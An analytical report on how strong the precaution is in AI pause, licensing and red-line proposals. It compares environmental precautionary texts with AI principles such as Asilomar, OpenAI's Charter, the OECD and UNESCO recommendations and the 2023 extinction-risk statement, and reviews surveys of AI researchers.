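# How Strong Is the Precaution in AI Pause, Licensing and Red-Line Proposals?

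## What makes a precautionary proposal weak or strong

Since 2017, researchers, company executives, legislators and diplomats have proposed pauses, licences and prohibitions for parts of artificial intelligence (AI) development. They have done so in open letters, lists of principles, bills and appeals to governments. A pause, or moratorium, halts an activity until a set date or until a condition is met. Licensing forbids an activity unless an authority has approved it beforehand. A red line prohibits some use or behaviour of AI regardless of its benefits. Most proponents want the measure in place before anyone has proved the danger, which makes the proposals precautionary.

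The precautionary principle took shape in West German environmental policy in the 1970s and spread into treaties and national laws. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it was partly a response to a record of acting too late. For example, regulators disregarded early signs that asbestos causes lung disease because the link was unproven, and by the time it was proved, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. More recently, legal scholars have applied the principle to AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argued in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that it obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction.

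There is no single precautionary principle. *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) mentions a list of 19 versions that the philosopher Per Sandin compiled in 1999. Some versions require very little, while others would keep whole technologies off the market. Calling an AI proposal "precautionary" is therefore not very informative unless the reader knows which version it resembles. Three short environmental texts cover most of the range.

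### Rio, Wingspread and the World Charter for Nature

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is probably the best-known formulation of the precautionary principle. It applies where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". In such cases "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

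Principle 15 prevents governments from using unfinished science as a reason for delay. A government can still argue that a measure would cost too much, because measures have to be cost-effective, or that its means are limited, because states apply the approach "according to their capabilities". The principle doesn't oblige the government to do anything in particular or settle who must prove what. Some philosophers therefore read it as a rule about which arguments people may use in a decision, a reading that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "argumentative". The philosopher Marko Ahteensuu reads it more narrowly still, pointing out in *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle in the Risk Management* (2022) that it only stops uncertainty from being an excuse, without making it a justification for taking precautions.

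Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) reproduces the statement they agreed on and some of their reasons. They complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims with the difficult task of proving what hurt them. Under their rule, people should take precautions against any activity that "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects.

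The Wingspread Statement sets a lower threshold than the Rio Declaration, since the harm does not have to be serious or irreversible. It also drops the condition that measures be cost-effective. It calls for action, whereas the Rio Declaration only rules out using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone measures. It also places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity "rather than the public", but does not specify how much proof is enough or which measures to take. It asks for an examination of the full range of alternatives, "including no action", so a ban is one possible outcome among several.

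The UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) is the oldest of the texts and in one respect the strictest. Under paragraph 11, activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature "shall be avoided", with no mention of benefits. Activities likely to pose a significant risk need an exhaustive examination first, and their proponents have to demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. The clause that made the Charter famous reads, "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

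Under this clause, a gap in knowledge is enough to stop an activity, but only if the activity is already likely to pose a significant risk. An activity whose dangers are purely speculative could fall outside the clause, though it might well count as a "threat of harm" under the Wingspread wording. The clause also uses "should" where the duties around it use "shall", which leaves some room for exceptions.

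### Weak, strong and middle forms

Weak precaution is the claim that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off protective measures. It permits action but doesn't require any particular measure. Principle 15 is the usual example. Strong precaution is the claim that an activity that may cause serious harm must not go ahead until someone has shown that it is safe enough. In a middle form, uncertainty about a threat justifies or even requires protective measures, but the activity can continue in the meantime.

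Wiener and Rogers distinguished three versions of the precautionary principle. In the mildest, uncertainty does not justify inaction. In the second, uncertainty justifies action. The most aggressive shifts both the burden and the standard of proof, so regulators forbid an activity until its proponent shows that it poses no risk or an acceptable one. Wiener and Rogers found the first two unconvincing. They argued that decisions always involve some uncertainty, so a rule that uncertainty is no excuse leaves open what to do. They also argued that nobody can know which measures would prevent a harm without knowing what causes it.

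The Wingspread statement, the text that authors most often cite as the model of strong precaution, spans the middle and strongest versions. Its sentence calling for precautionary measures is the example given for the middle version, while its sentence about the burden of proof belongs with the strongest. A reader who quotes only one of these sentences will misclassify the statement.

The middle form has a permissive and a mandatory variant. The French economist Olivier Godard, whom Ahteensuu quotes, used this difference to distinguish weak from strong precaution. In his weak version, restricting a dangerous activity before there is proof may be justified, and in his strong version it is imperative. A law that compels developers to publish a safety plan would therefore count as strong on Godard's usage. It would not on the definitions given above, because development continues while developers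 write the plan.

Richard Stewart, an American legal scholar, used a finer scale with four steps. At the first, uncertainty does not rule out regulation. At the second, regulators set limits with a margin of safety, below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm. At the third, they require the best available technology unless the proponent of an activity shows that it poses no appreciable risk. At the fourth, they prohibit the activity unless the proponent shows this. *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty* (Stewart, 2002) counts both technology controls and prohibition as strong precaution, but this report uses the term only for prohibition. The distinction matters for AI because a rule can put the burden of proof on developers and still let them continue, under safeguards, while they try to meet it.

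Whether strong precaution is a good idea is a separate dispute. Stewart thought it conceptually unsound. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein called it paralysing because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), Sachs defended it, partly because it makes firms research health and environmental risks.

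### Five questions to ask of any proposal

Sandin's 1999 analysis broke precautionary formulations into parts, which *A Precautionary Tale* lists as threat, uncertainty, action and command. "Command" is the binding force of the instruction, whether "may", "should" or "must". The economist Alan Randall later wrote the core of the principle as a template, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. Under this template, evidence stronger than *E* of a threat more serious than *T* calls for a remedy more potent than *R*. Lowering *E* or *T* makes the rule apply more often, and raising *R* makes the required remedy stronger.

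The template has no place for who must prove what, or for how long the remedy lasts. Adding those gives five questions:

1. What harm? The harm threshold is how bad the feared outcome must be. Drafters can put it in words such as "irreversible" or "catastrophic", or in numbers of deaths or dollars.
2. How much evidence? The evidential trigger is how much sign of danger there must be before the measure applies.
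3. What remedy? It may be study, disclosure, a pause, a licence or a ban, and it may be optional or compulsory.
4. Who must prove what, and to what standard? The burden of proof falls either on those who want to restrict the activity or on those who want to carry it out. The standard of proof is how convincing their case must be, for example reasonable care, scientific consensus or proof beyond a reasonable doubt.
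5. When does it end? The exit condition is the event or date that lifts the measure.

The philosopher Neil Manson described a precautionary rule with the lowest possible evidential trigger. Under this "catastrophe principle", the mere possibility that an activity causes a catastrophe justifies a remedy, however improbable the catastrophe is. Ahteensuu rejected the principle because almost any imagined threat would qualify. If the remedy could also cause a catastrophe, the principle would both recommend and forbid it. Ahteensuu concluded that a usable rule needs some evidence, but not conclusive evidence.

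People often confuse the burden of proof, which is who must prove something, with the standard of proof, which is how much they must prove. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, strong precaution usually means that proponents must show safety up to a certain threshold, where previously opponents had to show harm up to a certain threshold. How demanding the proposal is then depends almost entirely on the threshold. Critics sometimes attack strong precaution as if it required developers to prove that an activity has no harmful consequences at all, which no developer could do, because tests can only look for harms that someone has thought of. The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about the risks, because a company that has to show safety has an incentive to investigate, while a company whose product is presumed safe may prefer not to.

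A stop imposed because a risk is poorly understood should in principle end once the risk is understood, which requires someone to be studying it. The European Commission recognised this in its 2000 communication on precaution, which, according to Wiener and Rogers, provides for research to continue after the measures take effect. The environmental texts are less explicit.

| Question | Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Wingspread statement | World Charter, paragraph 11(b) |
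|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any harm to health or the environment | Significant risk to nature |
| Evidence | A threat, short of full certainty | A threat, with some causal links still open | The activity is likely to pose the risk |
| Remedy | Cost-effective measures, none compulsory | Unspecified measures that people "should" take | Prior examination; no go-ahead while effects are unclear |
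| Proof | Not assigned | On the proponent, no standard given | On the proponent, to show that benefits outweigh damage |
| End | Not stated | Not stated | By implication, once people understand the effects |

No column is strongest on every row. Wingspread has the lowest thresholds for harm and evidence, and the Charter has the most drastic remedy.

Ahteensuu found the same unevenness among scholars. Some call a version strong because it needs little evidence, others because it reverses the burden of proof, because its measures are compulsory, or because it ignores costs and benefits. So one author can call a text strong and another call it weak. Edward Soule, for example, held that in a strong version regulators look at environmental risk in isolation from benefits. Paragraph 11(b) of the Charter would not qualify by that test, since proponents are supposed to argue from benefits. Ahteensuu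 advised dropping the two labels and stating the criterion instead.

The labels "weak" and "strong" work for single claims, provided that their definitions stay fixed, but a whole document is better described by a profile, with one answer to each question. One proposal might call for a worldwide ban on some kind of AI, but only after most scientists agree that a catastrophe is near, which may never happen. Another might apply to any conceivable misuse but require only an annual report. Adding the answers up into one score would make the two look alike, although they would have very different effects on a company deciding what to build next.

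### Precaution and prevention

Prevention is action against a harm whose cause is established, while precaution is action against one whose cause is still uncertain. The same measure can be either, depending on what is known at the time. A ban on asbestos would have been precaution while its link to lung disease was only suspected, and was prevention after scientists had confirmed the link.

In *The Precautionary Principle*, Sandin says, roughly, that someone takes a precaution against an outcome when they act in order to prevent it, do not think it certain or highly probable that it would otherwise happen, and have good reasons to think that it might happen and that the action will help. The last condition excludes superstition, such as carrying a charm against shipwreck, because the person has no good reason to expect the charm to work.

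The Rio Declaration includes both prevention and precaution. Principle 14, which discourages the transfer to other countries of substances "found to be harmful to human health", is preventive, and Principle 15 is precautionary. The border between them is not sharp, since science never establishes a cause with complete certainty, and people can disagree about which side a given harm falls on. The distinction still matters because someone who can point to an established cause does not need the precautionary principle to justify a restriction. With AI, a rule against a screening tool that has demonstrably turned away qualified applicants would be prevention, and a rule against training a model that might one day escape human control would be precaution. A single proposal can contain both, and evidence for the first kind of harm is not automatically evidence for the second.

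### A test case

Suppose a developer plans to train a model stronger than any yet released. Tests of its predecessor were inconclusive. Reviewers of the plan put the chance of losing control of the new model, meaning that nobody could reliably stop or correct it, anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent.

The reviewers know what they are afraid of, but their estimates of its likelihood differ by a factor of a hundred. Decision theorists would therefore not call this a case of risk, which in their technical sense requires definite probabilities. It is not a case of complete ignorance either, because none of the estimates is zero or 50 percent.

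Under a weak rule, a regulator may require tighter security, outside monitoring or a delay now, and the developer cannot object that the science is unsettled. But the regulator may also decide that those measures cost too much. If it does nothing, training can start immediately. A mandatory middle rule would require someone to take some protective step, but training could begin at the same time.

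Under a strong rule, a developer cannot start training until it has shown that the model is safe enough, and inconclusive tests do not meet that requirement.

How long the stop lasts depends on how much risk the standard allows. Suppose reviewers' estimates of the risk range from 0.1 to 10 percent. If the limit is 1 percent, the most optimistic reviewers are already satisfied, but the most pessimistic put the risk at ten times the limit. Better tests might bring their estimates closer together. If the limit is 0.01 percent, even the lowest estimate is ten times too high, and the developer would probably need a different model or much better safeguards. If the limit is 10 percent, the run could go ahead at once, even under a strong rule.

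If the limit stays at 1 percent but the regulator must show that the chance is higher, the regulator fails on the same evidence and training proceeds. Either way of assigning the burden will sometimes give the wrong result. A rule that stops the run risks losing a model that would have been harmless, which Wiener and Rogers call a false positive, and a rule that allows the run risks a false negative. Which mistake is worse depends on what the model would have been good for and on whether people could recover from losing control of it. The reviewers' percentages don't measure either.

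For some strong rules, the percentages also hardly matter. In 2003 the philosopher Martin Peterson formulated one, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level. If losing control of the model is that bad, Peterson's rule excludes the training run whether the probability is 0.1 percent or 10 percent, and further testing could make the run permissible only by bringing the estimate down to zero.

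## Caution in proportion to expected impact: AI principles before 2023

Between 2017 and 2021, companies, professional bodies, campaign groups and international organisations published dozens of lists of principles for AI. The best-known lists call for some form of caution, but few name a point at which a developer has to stop.

The Asilomar principles were among the first sets of AI principles. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, brought AI researchers and entrepreneurs to a conference at Asilomar in California. According to the institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), groups there discussed which basic principles "we could all agree on". These discussions led to a list of 23 principles, which about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed.

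### Four principles from Asilomar

Principles 19 to 22 in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) deal with advanced AI and its risks. The first, "Capability Caution", is a rule about belief. Because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". A planner who follows it cannot dismiss a danger by assuming AI will never be capable enough to cause it. But the planner doesn't have to assume that AI has no limits, since that is also a strong assumption.

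Like Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, Capability Caution removes one reason for ignoring a threat, but it is weaker because it mentions neither harm nor protective measures. A company could follow it fully, conclude that superhuman AI is possible, and build it as fast as it can. The rule would also no longer apply if experts came to agree on a limit.

Principle 20, "Importance", adds that advanced AI might profoundly change "the history of life on Earth" and calls for "commensurate care and resources". Principle 21, "Risks", states more exactly that risks from AI systems, especially catastrophic or existential ones, must be subject to "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". The word "must" makes this a duty, which applies even if nobody has proved a danger and requires effort in proportion to the expected impact.

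Under Principle 22, AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. The principle requires these measures regardless of how likely a bad outcome is, rather than scaling them to the expected impact. It is the mandatory middle form of precaution, since developers may continue their work. It arguably does not cover a system that turns out to be good at AI research but was not designed to improve itself.

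Principle 10 comes closest to a standard of proof. Under this principle, designers should build highly autonomous systems so that their goals "can be assured to align with human values". The signatories did not specify who should give the assurance, or what should happen if nobody can.

### What "expected impact" demands

In cost-benefit analysis, the expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A 10 percent chance of an accident that kills 100 people has an expected loss of 10 deaths, as does a 1 percent chance of one that kills 1,000. The Asilomar participants may have used "expected impact" more loosely, but this is its usual technical meaning. On that reading, a low probability is a reason to take fewer precautions, whereas under Manson's catastrophe principle the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to justify them.

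Such a rule can require strong precautions even against an improbable danger, if the potential loss is large enough. Suppose a government will spend up to $10 million to prevent one death, and some measure would eliminate a risk of human extinction, which would kill 8 billion people.

| Risk | Expected deaths | Most the government would spend |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent chance of 100 deaths | 10 | $100 million |
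| One-in-a-billion chance of extinction | 8 | $80 million |
| One-in-a-million chance of extinction | 8,000 | $80 billion |
| 0.1 percent chance of extinction | 8 million | $80 trillion |

A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify spending $80 billion, though most people ignore risks that small in daily life. A 0.1 percent chance would justify spending more than half of annual world economic output. Counting people who would otherwise have been born later raises these amounts further. If extinction also prevented 100 trillion future lives, even the one-in-a-billion risk would have an expected loss of 100,000 lives and justify spending $1 trillion. The rule would then work much like the catastrophe principle and face the same objection, that the countermeasures might carry their own tiny risk of extinction.

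A demanding rule like this still differs from strong precaution. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. A strong rule with a limit of 0.01 percent would allow it with no further spending once its developer had shown that the risk was that low. The Asilomar rule could require $80 billion of safety work on the same system, but would not necessarily delay development while that work was done.

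The answer also depends heavily on a number that nobody could measure in 2017. The second and third rows of the table differ by a factor of a thousand, and a regulator had no data to determine which was closer to the truth. The principle doesn't make anyone responsible for estimating the number. A developer who puts the risk at one in a billion and a critic who puts it at one in a thousand could both sign the principle in good faith and still disagree about almost everything it requires.

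Principle 21 also leaves out part of an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It ties the effort to the size of the risk, while an economist would also ask how much the effort reduces the risk and what it costs. If no known measure helps, an economist would recommend spending nothing on mitigation, except perhaps on research, but the principle read literally still calls for a large effort. It also doesn't mention the benefits of AI. Suppose that a delay would eliminate a one-in-a-million risk of extinction but also postpone medical discoveries, leading to 10,000 deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would prevent 8,000 expected deaths, fewer than it would cause, so it would fail a cost-benefit test.

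### Two promises to stop

Two documents from 2018 describe a situation in which an organisation has to stop. One is the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which The Public Voice, a civil society coalition, presented in Brussels in October. More than 150 experts and 40 organisations had already endorsed the guidelines, according to *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels* (2018), an announcement by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group.

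The last of the 12 guidelines is a "termination obligation", which requires an institution that has set up an AI system to terminate it "if human control of the system is no longer possible". A draft that EPIC posted in September required termination earlier, if the institution "will lose control of the system". The final wording is less precautionary because a credible forecast of losing control is no longer enough to trigger the obligation. The institution has to act only once control is gone, when it may no longer be able to terminate anything. The obligation could still have some effect, since people might lose the ability to steer a system and still be able to unplug it.

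Most of the precaution in the Guidelines comes from a different obligation, that institutions should deploy a system "only after an adequate evaluation" of its purpose, benefits and risks. The Public Voice added in an explanatory memorandum that if the assessment reveals substantial risks, "the project should not move forward". As under strong precaution, the institution has to investigate first, but the requirement to stop depends on finding a danger. The memorandum gives no clear instruction for an inconclusive evaluation, whereas the World Charter for Nature treats incomplete understanding as a reason not to proceed. The institution also appears to be free to do the evaluation itself.

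The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *The Universal Guidelines for AI After 5 Years* (2023) reported that many of the Guidelines' principles had entered national law and international policy frameworks. The Center supports the Guidelines, and its assessment covers them as a whole rather than the termination obligation specifically.

OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory, made the other promise in its Charter of April 2018. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that competition late in a race to build AGI might leave no time for adequate safety precautions. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next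 two years".

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it instead has a numerical trigger, which is unusual for the period, but the number measures the rival's progress rather than danger. OpenAI would have to stop competing even if AGI looked safe, but not if AGI looked dangerous and the leading project was careless, or if OpenAI itself was in the lead. Because the rival would carry on with OpenAI's help, the promise is a precaution against racing and might not delay AGI at all. OpenAI also left the details to case-by-case agreements, and committed in the same document to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

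OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Willison (2026) found in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the text of the Charter had not changed since at least March 2019. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but by then the company had published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by its chief executive that does not contain the promise. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. It is probably more accurate to say that the company has stopped repeating the promise without formally withdrawing it. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its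 mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business.

The 2026 principles do contain some precaution. OpenAI intends to keep "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" when deciding how much freedom to give its users, and to relax constraints as evidence comes in. Altman also expected that OpenAI would at times work with governments and other developers to make sure they had "sufficiently solved" serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That resembles strong precaution, but it is a prediction about OpenAI's future conduct, and Altman doesn't specify what would trigger such a period or how to judge whether a problem is sufficiently solved.

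Altman described OpenAI's earlier nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, as "a misplaced worry". The absence of harm doesn't settle whether the caution was reasonable at the time, because precautions against uncertain harms often turn out to be unnecessary. The episode led OpenAI to adopt "iterative deployment", releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them. Under that strategy, much of the evidence about safety arrives after release, while strong precaution requires it beforehand.

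### Precaution in public declarations

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation, cites the precautionary principle several times. It says that robots and AI should move from research to the market "after appropriate safety evaluations in compliance with the precautionary principle". It also calls for common criteria, in line with the principle, for choosing the areas where developers could test robots in real conditions.

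An annex to the resolution goes further, with a model "licence for designers" under which a robotics engineer "may not deploy a robot without safeguarding the safety, efficacy and reversibility" of its operation. Designers should also get approval from a research ethics committee before testing a robot in real surroundings, which is close to licensing. The annex even sets a harm threshold for research, which should normally pose no greater risk than people meet in ordinary life. But the accompanying code of conduct is voluntary, and under it precautions should be "proportional to the level of protection" and also encourage progress.

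Elsewhere, the resolution calls for caution from lawmakers, so developers as well as regulators could find support in it. One recital recommends a "gradualist, pragmatic and cautious approach" to future AI initiatives so that the European Union does not stifle innovation. Another states that rules on liability, transparency and accountability "must not affect the process of research, innovation and development in robotics".

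The Commission could refuse the Parliament's request if it gave its reasons, according to EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017). After the vote, the Greens/EFA spokesperson Max Andersson said the importance of the precautionary principle had to be established "from the outset". The Commission's response in May 2017 included initiatives on product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding, according to the National Law Review. These addressed much of what the Parliament had asked for, mostly on liability and standards.

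*The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) followed consultations with more than 500 citizens, experts and entrepreneurs, and includes a principle of prudence. In its one-sentence form, the principle requires anyone who helps to develop AI to try to foresee the "adverse consequences" of its use and take "appropriate measures to avoid them". This duty falls on individuals and applies to harms they can foresee, even without proof. The sentence gives little guidance about harms that nobody can foresee, or about when the appropriate measure is to stop. A supporter of the Declaration interviewed by Innovating Canada later argued that it "must evolve with binding norms", including possible sanctions.

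The governments of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, used more moderate language in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Under its safety principle, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks, so some risk is acceptable. The OECD's commentary on the principle, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, states that consumer protection and similar laws already identify which safety risks are unreasonable, and leaves governments to determine how far those laws apply to AI.

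In 2024 the OECD added to its AI Recommendation that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". A risk of harm is enough for this provision to apply. It calls for a working means of stopping the system but doesn't oblige anyone to use it. The Recommendation is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

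The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which UNESCO adopted in November 2021, probably has the strictest wording of any intergovernmental text of the period. It calls for a risk assessment and measures "to preclude the occurrence of such harm" wherever there is a "possible occurrence of any harm" to people, rights, society or the environment. Taken literally, this sets as low a harm threshold as the Wingspread Statement and a more ambitious remedy.

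UNESCO also placed a burden of justification on those who want to use AI. They should show that the method is proportionate to a legitimate aim, respects human rights and rests on "rigorous scientific foundations". AI actors should broadly test systems that pose potential risks to human rights before releasing them on the market. Public authorities should assess their own systems and prohibit uses that would violate the state's human rights obligations. Together, these provisions come close to strong precaution for certain uses of AI. However, member states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", and UNESCO warned that certification schemes should not hinder innovation through excessive paperwork.

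### Agreement and its price

Two reviews looked for what the many lists had in common. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019), analysed 84 documents and sorted their contents into 11 principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73 and non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harm, in 60. The review counted precaution under non-maleficence, together with prevention, safety and security, so the count of 60 doesn't show how many documents called for action before a danger was proven.

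A year later, Jessica Fjeld and four colleagues compared 36 documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all of them, safety and security in 81 percent, and human control of technology in 69 percent. About half called for some kind of impact assessment.

Neither review counted how many documents assign a burden of proof or set an evidential trigger. But the reviewers drew their categories from the documents, and no category for burdens or triggers emerged, which is indirect evidence that such clauses were uncommon. Jobin and her colleagues also found that documents using the same principle differed over what it meant, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice.

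There is a reasonable case for such vagueness. In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether advanced AI was near or even possible, and a list with a numerical limit on risk would probably have lost many of its signatories. Precise wording can also become outdated. The European Parliament's criteria for a "smart robot" included "at least a minor physical support", which would have excluded the chatbots at the centre of public debate a few years later, while the phrase "risks posed by AI systems" still covers them. General principles can be a starting point for stricter texts, as the UNESCO Recommendation and the Universal Guidelines later were for campaigners who wanted red lines, and they can be revised. The OECD text gained its provision on overriding systems five years after governments first agreed to the principles.

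The argument against the principles is that their vague parts were the ones that mattered for a company's decisions. Without an agreed probability, nobody can show that a developer's safety work is out of proportion to the expected impact and therefore breaks Principle 21. Stating a probability does not solve this if the organisation that made the promise also judges whether the condition has been met, as OpenAI does under its Charter. Defenders could reply that the principles were meant to shape professional norms, which work without penalties. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference, was not satisfied with the results. When it called for a pause in 2023, it quoted the Importance principle and complained that this level of planning and management was not happening.

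## Expert concern as grounds for action: the 2023 extinction-risk statement

On May 30, 2023, two months after that call for a pause, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. The signatories wrote that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

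The signatories answered only one of the five questions to ask of a precautionary proposal, the one about harm. They gave no probability, remedy, burden of proof or exit condition. Instead, they ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Under the Asilomar principles, developers should match their efforts to a risk's expected impact. The 2023 ranking could be the result of such a calculation, but the statement includes no numbers.

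### The argument behind the sentence

A reader who wants to get from the harm to the rank has to supply an argument, which probably runs like this:

1. Human extinction would be an extreme harm.
2. The chance that AI will cause it is real enough to matter.
3. People can reduce that chance.
4. A harm that is extreme, real enough and reducible deserves a place among the world's priorities.

Few people dispute the first premise. Anyone who calls for mitigation assumes the third, but its meaning depends on what would work. If better engineering can make advanced AI safe, a company can sign the statement and continue developing it. If the only effective measure is not to build such systems, the executives who signed endorsed far more than they probably intended. The fourth premise concerns how to divide money and attention. A sceptic could accept the other three and still think that the same effort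 would save more lives elsewhere.

The second premise contains the evidence threshold for action, but "real enough" has no fixed value. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, asks what probability of human extinction "a benevolent social planner" would tolerate in return for the faster economic growth that AI might bring. A planner deciding only whether to fund safety research could reasonably act on a much lower probability than one deciding whether to forbid a technology.

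The statement goes further than weak precaution because it calls for mitigation. It falls well short of strong precaution because it does not require anyone to stop or to show that anything is safe. It is closest to the middle form, though it does not specify a measure.

The 2023 statement contains no evidence for its second premise, and the press release opens with its signatories, so the experts' concern in effect served as the evidence.

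### What AI researchers have answered

Signatures show that some experts are worried, but not how many are unworried. The usual source for that is a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues. The answers date from October 2023, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

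One version of the survey question asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who got this version, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Other respondents got slightly different wordings, which are given in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Everyone also answered a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes.

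| What the question asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 5 percent |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10 percent |
| The same, from AI advances within the next 100 years | 5 percent |
| Extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction | 5 percent |

Grace and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. About a third of all respondents were therefore hopeful on balance but saw a serious danger.

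O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) asked a different question and got a very different impression. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they asked researchers in June and July 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Their data set holds 4,260 responses. Only 3 percent named existential risk, while 10.6 percent named malicious use, 9.9 percent misuse and 8.8 percent misinformation. Another 4 percent named alignment and control (whether AI systems will follow human values and stay under human direction). In answer to a separate question, 87 percent said that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks.

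These results are compatible with those of AI Impacts, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. But the statement concerns priorities as well as probabilities, and the UCL question comes closer to asking about priorities. Its results don't suggest that most researchers would have ranked extinction first. However, agreeing with the statement only requires ranking extinction near the top, and a question that allows one worry can't measure that.

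In the newest survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, which is work on the most capable models (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, November 2026). This is closer to a policy than anything in the 2023 statement, but it is weaker evidence of concern about extinction, since people can want a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks. "Slowing or stopping" also covers everything from a short delay to a ban.

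### Wording, selection and spread

In the table, the median estimate for extinction through loss of control is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because the first is one way the second could happen and so cannot be more likely. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the difference most likely comes from the wording. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

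Questions about timing produced larger framing effects. Respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. They gave the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation, a nearly identical milestone, only by 2116. In another study, which AI Impacts discusses, people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replied that this effect has appeared only once, and that a researcher who meant 0.0001 percent would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. The reply is reasonable for the median, but it doesn't show that 5 percent is a considered estimate rather than a way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

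The second problem is that people worried about extinction may be more likely to answer. To reduce this risk, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered payment and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15 percent responded. Those who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent, which is good evidence that committed safety researchers did not produce the result.

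The UCL team invited 99,516 people with papers in an online repository, and 7,595 of them began the survey, which the team reports as a response rate of 7.6 percent. AI Impacts puts that rate at 4 percent by counting only the responses the team analysed, but the 15 percent rate for its own survey includes everyone who answered anything. Counted in roughly the same way, the AI Impacts rate is about twice the UCL rate, not four times.

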